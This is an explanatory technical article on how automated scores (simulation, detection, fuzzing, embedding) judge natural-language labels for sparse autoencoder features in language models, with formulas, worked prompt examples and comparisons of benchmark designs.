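# Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for sparse autoencoder feature labels

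## Feature labels and the simulation score they were first judged by

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into features, parts that a person can examine one at a time. A large autoencoder has millions of features, too many for people to read through, so a second language model writes a short natural-language label for each. Some of these labels are wrong, and many are only roughly right. Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores automatically test how well a label predicts where in a text its feature is active, using little compute. Researchers devised all three as alternatives to an older test called simulation, and their design is hard to follow without knowing how that test works.

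### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, and that it can do this because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

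A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It approximates the activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. The encoder half of the network computes the strengths as $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c)_i$, where $W$ and $c$ are learned weights and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder half adds the directions back up into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

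$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to exactly zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the second term and kept only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer and is zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) went up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in 2024, though Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of those were still firing.

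### How an explainer writes a label

The labelling procedure behind most scores in use today comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025). They ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text, in batches of 256, and recorded where each feature fired. Fewer than 60 features fired on a typical token. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Google's Gemma 2 9b, about 30 per cent of features fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15 per cent never fired.

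For each remaining feature, a language model called the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, received 40 activating contexts. These are 32-token windows of text in which the feature is non-zero on at least one token. Angle brackets marked the active tokens, and a list of activation strengths followed each window. The explainer's task was to describe concisely what the examples had in common. One worked example in the prompt shows three snippets with marked phrases such as "over the moon" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Papers call such a description an explanation or an interpretation.

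The quality of a label depends on which windows of text the explainer is given. For one feature, given only the strongest activations, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Given activations of all strengths, it wrote a wider label that included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which scored better. For another feature, the strongest activations led to a clear label about food and leftovers, while a sample from the full range led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored much worse. A feature that depends on a stretch of text longer than the window will probably get a poor label.

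A label is a guess about how a feature behaves on all other text, made from a very small sample of forty 32-token windows, or 1,280 tokens. The natural way to check the label is to give it to a second language model that has not seen the feature's activations and ask it to predict them on new text. This second model is the judge, which papers call the scorer or the simulator.

### Simulation, step by step

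Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this check at OpenAI. They worked on neurons, since sparse autoencoders for language models were only just appearing, and used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to judge them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, carried the method over to autoencoder features and gave the recipe in full:

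1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public text corpus. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to the explainer, with the value for each token, and ask for a label.
3. Give the judge the label and ten other fragments, five of them highly activating and five chosen at random from those where the feature's activation varies at all. The judge predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token.
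4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations over all 640 tokens.
5. Skip the feature if fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation in its activation.

In step 3, the usual implementation averages the values from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge because OpenAI's public interface returned these probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

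Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predicted and true activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction doesn't change $r$, so the judge has to get the pattern right but not the scale. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

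Most early scores were low. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the summary that accompanied the paper, reports that the team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and found just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the label is bad, or that no short label exists because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to label, adjusting each direction to raise its own score. The directions averaged 0.718 in a layer where neurons averaged 0.147. This gap overstates the advantage of directions, because the search optimised the same score it reported, but it did suggest that neurons were the wrong thing to label.

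The mix of text in step 3 is called "top-and-random", and it is a compromise. Features fire so rarely that ten random fragments would seldom contain a strong activation, and a correlation computed almost entirely on zeros is mostly noise. Cunningham and colleagues accept that random text would be the better test given enough of it, but simulation is too expensive to run on a larger sample. When they scored on random fragments alone, the scores fell significantly, although autoencoder features still beat the alternatives they tried, such as neurons and principal components. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same five steps.

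### The label as a yes/no classifier

Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used this case in a blog post of July 2024 to separate two ways in which a label can fail. The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The standard measures for these failures are precision and recall. Count the items where the judge, using the label, correctly predicts that the feature is active (true positives, TP), wrongly predicts that it is active (false positives, FP), wrongly predicts that it is inactive (false negatives, FN) and correctly predicts that it is inactive (true negatives, TN). Then

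$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the judge predicts. The broad label has high recall and low precision, and the narrow label has the reverse.

Simulation scoring overrates labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a label covering every "stop" scored high, although the feature fires on only some of them. They expect the problem to get worse as larger autoencoders yield rarer and more specific features. The problem comes more from the choice of text than from the correlation $r$. For a rare feature that is either on or off, $r$ is close to the square root of precision times recall. If only one "stop" in ten activates the feature, the broad label should therefore score about 0.32 on ordinary text. On fragments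 chosen because the feature fires in them, nearly every "stop" activates it, so the same label scores close to 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested the labels from Bills and colleagues against a stricter standard, that a neuron should fire on all and only the text that fits its label, and found high error rates even for the highest-confidence labels.

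Paulo and colleagues draw the conclusion that a label should serve as a yes/no classifier, which separates contexts where the feature fires from contexts where it does not. One of their reasons is statistical. Activations are nearly always zero, so a crude predictor that outputs zero when it expects the feature to be off, and the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects it to be on, could capture most of the variance. How much it captures is easy to work out. Let the feature fire on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when it does. The total variance is $p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\sigma^2$, and a perfect on/off predictor accounts for the first term only. Its share is

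$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}\quad\text{for small } p$$

That comes to 80 per cent if $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, 50 per cent if the two are equal, and only 20 per cent if $\sigma$ is twice $\mu$. The argument therefore requires the non-zero activations to be fairly similar in size as well as rare. Cunningham and colleagues describe their features as heavy-tailed, with a few very large activations, which weakens the argument.

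The other reason seems stronger and does not depend on this arithmetic. Simulation concentrates on text where the feature fires, which is a tiny part of what the model processes. Someone who relies on a label needs to know that the label does not apply to the rest.

A yes/no test ignores how strongly the feature fires. One of Cunningham and colleagues' features fires most strongly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. A yes/no test counts both responses as the same event, so a label that reversed the order would score just as well. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) objects to treating neurons as on or off because it discards information, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own precision and recall figures. Paulo and colleagues recover part of this information by sorting activating contexts by strength into ten equal groups, the activation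 deciles, and testing the label on a sample from each. This shows whether the label holds for weak activations as well as strong ones, although the judge never has to tell them apart.

### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when a test has more items of one kind than the other. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 activating contexts and 20 non-activating ones for each feature, so a judge that always answered "active" would have been right 71 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each kind:

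$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The judge that always answers "active" now gets 0.5, which is chance level.

Some tests give each item a number instead of a yes or no. For these the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For $m$ positive items with numbers $u_i$ and $n$ negative items with numbers $v_j$,

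$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[u_i>v_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_i=v_j]\right)$$

Chance is again 0.5, and AUROC requires no cut-off between "active" and "inactive". If the numbers are all 0 or 1, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

Neither measure changes with the proportion of positive items, which makes both easy to misread. A judge that is right on 90 per cent of activating contexts and 90 per cent of non-activating ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision, the share of flagged contexts that are activating, is also 0.9. But Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the data. If one context in a thousand is activating, the same judge's precision is below 1 per cent.

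### Three cheaper tests

EleutherAI's post introduced detection and fuzzing, and Paulo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the post, added embedding scores in the later paper. In detection, the judge reads whole contexts and uses the label to decide which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each context are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the label implies the feature should fire. Embedding scoring uses no judge. A small model turns the label and each context into vectors, the contexts are ranked by their similarity to the label, and the score is the AUROC of that ranking.

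## Detection: judging whole contexts

A detection test requires only one answer per context from the judge, whereas simulation requires a number for every token. Researchers can therefore use detection to test each label on more text and a wider range of activation strengths.

### From contexts to a score

Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 activating contexts, ten from each activation decile, and 100 contexts in which the feature never fires. The explainer has seen none of them. Because the activating contexts cover every decile equally, the share of them that the judge accepts estimates the label's recall over the feature's whole range of strengths. The non-activating contexts are random text, so they are easier to reject than hard negatives, which resemble the activating contexts.

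The next step is to shuffle the 200 contexts and give them to the judge five at a time with the label, which takes 40 prompts per feature. Nothing in the contexts marks where the feature fired. The prompt describes the judge as a "meticulous linguistics researcher", gives "male pronouns" as an example of a text feature, and includes an instruction to identify which examples possess the feature. The judge must reply with only a Python list containing a 1 or a 0 for each example, so that a program can read the answer. One sentence of the published prompt seems to belong to the fuzzing test. It calls for a 1 if the sentence "is correctly labeled" and a 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although detection contexts have no labelled tokens. The judge has to infer the real task from the rest of the prompt and several worked examples.

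One of these examples uses the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The five texts mention a tight end for the Patriots, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end at LSU, videos that are not eligible for ads, and a line-up of tackles and guards. The sample answer is [1,0,0,0,1]. The two texts unrelated to football clearly should get a 0, but the 0 for the defensive end is odd. If the label covers all positions, the third text should get a 1, and if it covers only the tight end, the fifth should get a 0. The answer would suit a feature for offensive positions, but the label doesn't mention offence. Judges often have to decide how literally to take a label, and two judges could reasonably differ.

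A program then compares the lists with the recorded activations. Suppose the judge accepts 82 of the 100 activating contexts and 9 of the 100 others. It is right on 82 per cent of the first group and 91 per cent of the second, so the detection score is

$$\frac{0.82+0.91}{2}=0.865$$

Because the two groups are the same size, this score equals the plain accuracy, 173 correct answers out of 200. If the 200 verdicts were independent, the standard error from the choice of contexts would be about 0.024, and the score also varies somewhat between runs. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between labels tested on separate samples could therefore easily be due to chance.

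Most features score lower than this. For the autoencoder with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.74, with the middle half of features between 0.63 and 0.85. The choice of judge changes these figures slightly. On the same labels, the median was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8b as judge, 0.74 with the 70b version and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more capable judge doesn't necessarily give higher scores, and scores from different judges are not directly comparable. EleutherAI found that scores from judges of different sizes correlate, and suggested estimating a calibration curve to convert between them.

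### Accuracy on weak activations

A single score can hide large differences in a label's accuracy between strong and weak activations. With ten contexts per decile, the 82 accepted contexts in the example might be split 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5, from the strongest decile to the weakest. The judge would then accept every context in the top two deciles but miss half of those in the weakest. One verdict changes a decile's accuracy by 0.1, so the pattern for a single feature is noisy, and researchers average over hundreds of features.

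Average accuracy does fall in the lower deciles. Paulo and colleagues, who used more than 500 features, found this however they chose the explainer's examples, and the fall was steepest for labels written from the strongest activations. EleutherAI had earlier seen the same decline with labels for 350 GPT-2 features.

The fall may occur because the label is too narrow and describes only what the strong activations have in common, or because the weak activations have so little in common with anything that no short label would cover them. EleutherAI leaned towards the second explanation, noting that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller autoencoders.

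Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, ran a test that uses no labels. The judge sees four contexts from one activation decile of a feature, plus one context that doesn't activate it, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher for the top decile than for the bottom one. Bad labels can't explain this gap, so at least part of the decline comes from the features themselves. But accuracy in the bottom decile was still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75 per cent. Weak activations of these features therefore follow a pattern that a good label could describe.

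In a variation, all five contexts activated the feature, but one came from a different activation decile. When four came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70b identified the odd one 51 per cent of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different, so it is risky to write a label from the strong ones alone.

### Which examples the explainer saw

The "buffer" feature shows how large this risk can be. The narrow label, written from its strongest activations, had a detection score of 0.74, and the wider one, which also covered "Buffy", scored 0.93. For the food feature, the label written from the strongest activations did better. It was clear and scored 0.89, while the label from the full range was vague and scored 0.54, barely above chance.

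Over many features these gains and losses nearly cancel. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.72 for labels from the strongest activations, and 0.74 for labels from both a random sample and a sample spread evenly over the activation range. The medians differ by only two points, but the choice of examples changed the score of the buffer feature by 19 points and that of the food feature by 35.

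Labels from the strongest activations tend to be narrow. They are better at rejecting non-activating contexts and worse at recognising weak activations. Balanced accuracy averages the rates of correct judgements on activating and non-activating contexts, so it can't show which kind of error a label makes. A score of 0.74 could come from a narrow label that accepts 50 per cent of activating contexts and rejects 98 per cent of the others, or from a broad one with these figures reversed. Reporting the two rates separately would require no extra measurements.

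The advantage of labels from the full range also depends partly on which contexts the test uses. EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the explainer's examples, including the top ten, twenty or forty, a sample from the top 200, a sample from all activations, and a mixture. Evenly sampled examples led to labels that worked better on weak activations, which EleutherAI notes is expected when the examples and the test contexts come from the same distribution. Paulo and colleagues add that the difference would not appear in a test on the strongest activations alone. The narrow label may be better for someone who wants to know what a very strong activation means, but someone who wants to interpret every firing needs the wide one.

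Other changes to the explainer's input had little effect. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 examples gave 0.73. Asking the explainer to reason step by step gave 0.73, and modest changes to the length of the examples made almost no difference. Labels written by people had a median of 0.74, the same as those from Llama 3.1 70b, although they covered only 100 features.

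### Lenient about tokens, strict about context

Detection doesn't require the judge to say where in a context the feature fires, so a label can score well even if it names the wrong token. Suppose a feature fires on the word "in" when a year follows, as in "in 1987", and its label is "four-digit years". The label would score well because nearly every activating context contains a year and most random contexts don't. The error may not matter to someone who only wants to know what sort of text activates the feature, but it matters to someone tracing how a model handles a sentence token by token.

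Labels that name a common token but leave out its context do badly. Imagine a feature that fires on "the" only in legal contracts, with the label "the word 'the'". A judge that takes the label literally accepts every context containing the word, and most contexts do. If a token makes up a fraction $q$ of ordinary text and its occurrences are roughly independent, a random window of $n$ tokens lacks it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The judge accepts all the activating contexts and rejects only the random ones that lack the token, so the expected score is about

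$$\frac{1+(1-q)^n}{2}$$

For $q=0.05$ and a window of 32 tokens, this comes to 0.60. The judge would score only a little above chance even though it was right about which word the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues observe that such labels can score high on fuzzing and relatively low on detection, which is one reason to run both tests.

Random non-activating contexts can expose a label that is too broad only if the label covers a fair amount of ordinary text. If the label names a word that makes up one token in ten thousand, the formula gives an expected score above 0.99, even if the feature fires on only a small share of the word's occurrences, because random text almost never contains the word.

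Some features get low scores although they have a clear function. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words associated with reputation and has a detection score of 0.6. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and there is no simple way to describe those places using only the text so far. EleutherAI describes a feature that promotes gendered pronouns. To use that label, the judge would have to predict whether the model under study was about to write "her" or "she", which is much harder than recognising a topic. A low detection score can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no pattern, or that the pattern lies in what the model does next.

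### Verdicts or probabilities

Paulo and colleagues suggest using the judge's token probabilities to measure its certainty. At each position in the list, the judge assigns some probability to writing a 1. Ranking the contexts by that probability would give an AUROC instead of a balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Suppose a judge gives every activating context a probability of 0.4 and every other context 0.1. It writes 0 each time, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but it ranks the contexts perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC measures whether the label contains the information needed to separate the contexts, while balanced accuracy also requires the judge to use the right threshold for writing 1.

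Even in the earlier example, with 82 and 9 acceptances, the AUROC could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 0.98 if the judge writes 1 whenever its probability passes a fixed cut-off. The AUROC depends on how the judge ranks each pair of one activating and one non-activating context. In 74.6 per cent of pairs ($0.82\times0.91$), the judge accepts only the activating context, so the ranking is right. In 1.6 per cent ($0.18\times0.09$), it accepts only the non-activating context, so the ranking is wrong. In the rest, both contexts get the same verdict, and the ranking depends on the probabilities. The balanced accuracy is 0.865 regardless, so a detection AUROC should not be compared with a detection accuracy. Computing the AUROC also requires access to the judge's probabilities, and since the judge writes its five answers in sequence, each probability may depend on the answers before it.

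### SAEBench's fourteen windows

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing whole autoencoders, adapts detection to grade an autoencoder by the average score of 1,000 of its features. For each feature, the judge, GPT-4o mini, receives 14 passages with no tokens marked: two with the highest activations, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten chosen at random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same test and describes it in more detail. Each passage contains 21 tokens, ten on either side of a central one. The judge receives all 14 at once and lists the numbers of those it predicts will activate the feature, or answers "None". A passage counts as activating only if the feature's activation exceeds 1 per cent of its maximum.

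The SAEBench score is plain accuracy over the 14 windows. If all ten random windows are inactive, a judge that always answers "None" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. The same judge would get 0.5 on Paulo and colleagues' test. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly above what this judge gets, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The mix of windows also favours narrow labels. Ten fourteenths of the score comes from rejecting random text, and the four activating windows come mostly from the strong end of the range, where narrow labels work best. The shorter windows help labels that name a common token. For $q=0.05$, the token is absent from 34 per cent of 21-token windows, compared with 19 per cent of 32-token windows.

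With 14 windows, one verdict changes a feature's score by 0.07, which is too coarse for judging individual labels. Averaging over 1,000 features removes almost all of this noise, and the average is what matters for the benchmark. It is less clear how much can be learned about an autoencoder from that average. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated tests of this kind often do not distinguish well between autoencoder designs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the average scores of 90 autoencoders with how well their features could steer a model, which means pushing its output towards a chosen concept by strengthening a feature. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was about 0.3, so autoencoders with better detection scores tended to be better for steering, but the relationship was weak.

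### Eight long passages and a harmonic mean

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed the test to suit a different kind of autoencoder. Theirs encodes the average activity over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, so a feature describes a whole passage instead of one token. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sees four active and four inactive contexts of 128 tokens each. If $r^+$ is the share of active contexts it accepts and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones it rejects, the feature's score is the harmonic mean

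$$\frac{2\,r^+r^-}{r^++r^-}$$

or zero if both shares are zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a label can't make up for failing on one kind of context by doing well on the other. The following table applies the three formulas to the same pairs of rates.

| Judge's behaviour with the label | Active accepted | Inactive rejected | Balanced accuracy | SAEBench accuracy | Harmonic mean |
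|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Narrow label | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Broad label | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |

The formulas give nearly the same score to a good label that works about equally well on activating and non-activating contexts, but their scores diverge when a label works much better on one kind than the other. The narrow label scores 20 points higher than the broad one on SAEBench's accuracy, while the two labels score equally on the other two measures. The harmonic mean has no simple chance level, since a judge that always gives the same answer gets 0, while one that flips a coin for each of the eight contexts gets 0.43 on average. With so few contexts, a single miss lowers a perfect harmonic mean to 0.86, whereas one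 error in Paulo and colleagues' 200 contexts lowers the score by 0.005.

The instructions differ too. Wang and colleagues tell the explainer to summarise topic, style, intent or function and not to look for a trigger token, and they tell the judge to treat each context as an indivisible unit. These instructions suit features that follow the subject of a passage, but they put token-level features at a disadvantage, because a feature that fires reliably on one word gets a label about the topics in which that word occurred. Wang and colleagues use the score to compare their chunk-level autoencoders with token-level ones, so some of any difference may come from the instructions rather than the quality of the features.

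## Fuzzing: judging marked tokens

A label can have a high detection score even if it names the wrong token, because the judge only has to recognise the kind of text. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The judge again reads a label and several contexts, but double angle brackets enclose some of the tokens in each context, and the judge decides whether the feature would fire on those tokens. EleutherAI took the name from software testing, where fuzzing means giving a program faulty input to find its weak points. Here the faulty input is a context with the brackets around the wrong tokens.

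### The prompt and its worked example

Paulo and colleagues' published fuzzing prompt begins like the one for detection. They then tell the judge that the examples contain the feature, that brackets enclose the parts that strongly represent it, and that some examples may have the wrong parts marked. The judge must answer 1 only if "every marked token is representative of the feature", and 0 otherwise. They add that all, some or none of the examples could be correct. As in detection, the judge gets five shuffled items at a time and replies with a list of five digits.

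The worked example reuses the label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position." The sample answer is [1,0,0,1,1].

| Text | Marked tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Gronkowski, tight end for the Patriots | "tight end" | 1 |
| Offensive line coaches, who are large and demanding men | "about", "men" | 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington speaking at a media day | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
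| A remark on running backs, then news of a defensive end's injury | "running backs", "end" | 1 |
| A line-up of tackles and guards | "line", "tackle", "tackle", "guard" | 1 |

All five texts are about football, so a judge that considered only the topic would accept all of them and make two mistakes. In the text about coaches, neither marked word relates to a position. In the LSU text, "Defensive" is part of a position's name but "to the" isn't, and one bad mark is enough for a 0. In the text about the injury, the brackets enclose "end" but leave out "Defensive", and the answer is still 1 because the judge only has to check the tokens inside the brackets.

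The example also encourages a broad reading of the label, since running backs, tackles and guards all count although the label specifies the tight end. In the detection prompt, by contrast, the sample answer for the LSU defensive end was 0. The two prompts therefore encourage different readings of the same label, which alone could cause some of the difference between a feature's detection and fuzzing scores.

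The fuzzing score is the balanced accuracy of the verdicts. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76, with the middle half of features between 0.67 and 0.86, which is close to their results for detection. The two features whose labels depended heavily on the explainer's examples show the same pattern under fuzzing. The narrow label for the "buffer" feature scored 0.80 and the wide one 0.95, while the clear label for the food feature scored 0.89 and the vague one 0.57.

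### Where the wrong marks go

Correctly marked items are easy to make because the brackets go around the tokens on which the feature fired. For wrongly marked items, researchers have to choose which tokens to bracket, and they have done so in different ways.

In July 2024, EleutherAI made both correct and wrong fuzzing items from activating contexts. For each activation decile, the team took seven contexts and marked the active tokens in five and inactive tokens in the other two, which gave 50 correct items and 20 wrong ones per feature. Each wrong item had as many marks as the average across all the examples.

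Paulo and colleagues are less explicit about where the wrong marks go, saying only that brackets enclose potentially activating tokens. Parts of their prompt fit the 2024 design, since it introduces every text as containing the feature, and both wrong items in the worked example come from text about football. But the wrong marks seem more likely to have been in non-activating contexts, because the team scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts and described the wrong items for a URL feature as highlighted text that is not a link.

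Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe their own variant of fuzzing in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They choose a random token in a document where the feature never fires, put brackets around it, and keep the 20 tokens on either side.

The difference matters because the judge can often reject a wrong mark in a non-activating context without looking at the mark. Imagine a judge that ignores the brackets and answers 1 whenever the text as a whole fits the label. Let it accept a share $r^+$ of activating contexts and reject a share $r^-$ of non-activating ones. If the wrong marks are in activating contexts, this judge can't tell correct items from wrong ones, and its score is

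$$\frac{r^+ + (1-r^+)}{2}=0.5$$

If the wrong marks are in non-activating contexts, its score is

$$\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}$$

which is exactly its detection score. The judge from the detection example, with rates of 0.82 and 0.91, would get a fuzzing score of 0.865 without using a single bracket.

The next table compares this judge with one that reads labels literally and checks only the marked token. It uses two labels from the discussion of detection. The feature labeled "four-digit years" actually fires on "in" before a year, and the feature labeled "the word 'the'" fires on "the" only in legal contracts. Each wrong item has one randomly placed mark.

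| Judge and label | Detection | Fuzzing, wrong marks in activating contexts | Fuzzing, wrong marks in non-activating contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that ignores the brackets | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Literal judge, "four-digit years" | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Literal judge, "the word 'the'" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With the label about years, the literal judge rejects every correct item, because "in" is not a year, and it rejects nearly every wrong item too. The label therefore scores at chance level wherever the wrong marks are. Fuzzing reveals that the label names the wrong token if the judge checks which token is in brackets. A more lenient judge that answers 1 when it sees a year near the mark would give the label a score close to 1 if the wrong marks were in non-activating contexts.

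By contrast, the label "the word 'the'" gets the token right but leaves out the context. It still scores almost perfectly with both kinds of wrong mark. In a contract, every "the" activates the feature, so a wrong mark never falls on one. In other text, a random mark falls on "the" about one time in twenty. Revealing the missing context requires a wrong item with brackets around a "the" outside a contract.

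EleutherAI suggested two better ways of making wrong items. One is to replace the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, which would test whether a label for a group of words is precise enough. The other is to keep the token and rewrite the relevant words around it, using a model trained to fill in blanks. For example, replacing the legal vocabulary around "the" would produce an item that this label should fail. Researchers would have to run the rewritten text through the original model to check that the feature no longer fires.

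Readers of a published fuzzing score therefore need to know where the wrong marks were. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used fuzzing to check that a new training method had not made features harder to interpret. On the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the new features scored about the same as ordinary ones. The paper defines fuzzing as classifying whether highlighted tokens activate the feature, which fits either kind of wrong mark. If the wrong marks were in non-activating contexts, the result might show only that the labels for both sets of features identify the right sort of text equally well.

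### Items with several marks

Because every marked token has to fit the label, the number of marks affects how difficult an item is. Suppose the judge considers each mark separately, accepts a correct one with probability $a$, and mistakes a wrong one for correct with probability $\varepsilon$. An item with $n$ marks passes only if all $n$ of them pass, so if every item has $n$ marks, the expected score is

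$$\frac{a^n + 1-\varepsilon^n}{2}$$

The following table uses $a=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$.

| Marks per item | Correct items accepted | Wrong items rejected | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Extra marks make a wrong item easier to reject, because one obvious misfit is enough. In the LSU text, a judge might accept "defensive" alone, but marking "to the" as well makes the item clearly wrong. Extra marks also give the judge more chances to reject a correct item by mistake. In this calculation, the score rises slightly with a second mark, but by the fifth it is lower than with one. A judge that is equally reliable on every token would therefore give different scores to a feature that fires on single words and one that fires on long phrases.

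The formula probably overstates the loss on correct items, because correct marks often form a phrase, such as "over the moon", that the judge accepts or rejects as a whole. Randomly placed wrong marks are scattered and closer to independent, so the judge keeps most of the predicted advantage in rejecting them. A judge that ignores the label can also infer the answer from the number and arrangement of the marks.

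### The failure of 2024

When EleutherAI inspected its results, with Llama 3 70b as the judge, fuzzing and detection largely agreed on correctly marked contexts. On wrongly marked ones, the post reports that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". The team suspected that the task was too hard, which worried them because random marks should be easy to spot. They suggested trying more worked examples and stronger judges.

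The pattern fits a judge that reads the text and mostly ignores the brackets. Such a judge would agree with detection on the correct items, but it would also accept the wrong ones, because they come from the same kind of text. Its fuzzing score would be 0.5 for good and bad labels alike. This might also explain why detection and fuzzing scores had no correlation in the post for labels written from random samples of activating contexts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because labels from better explainers got higher fuzzing scores.

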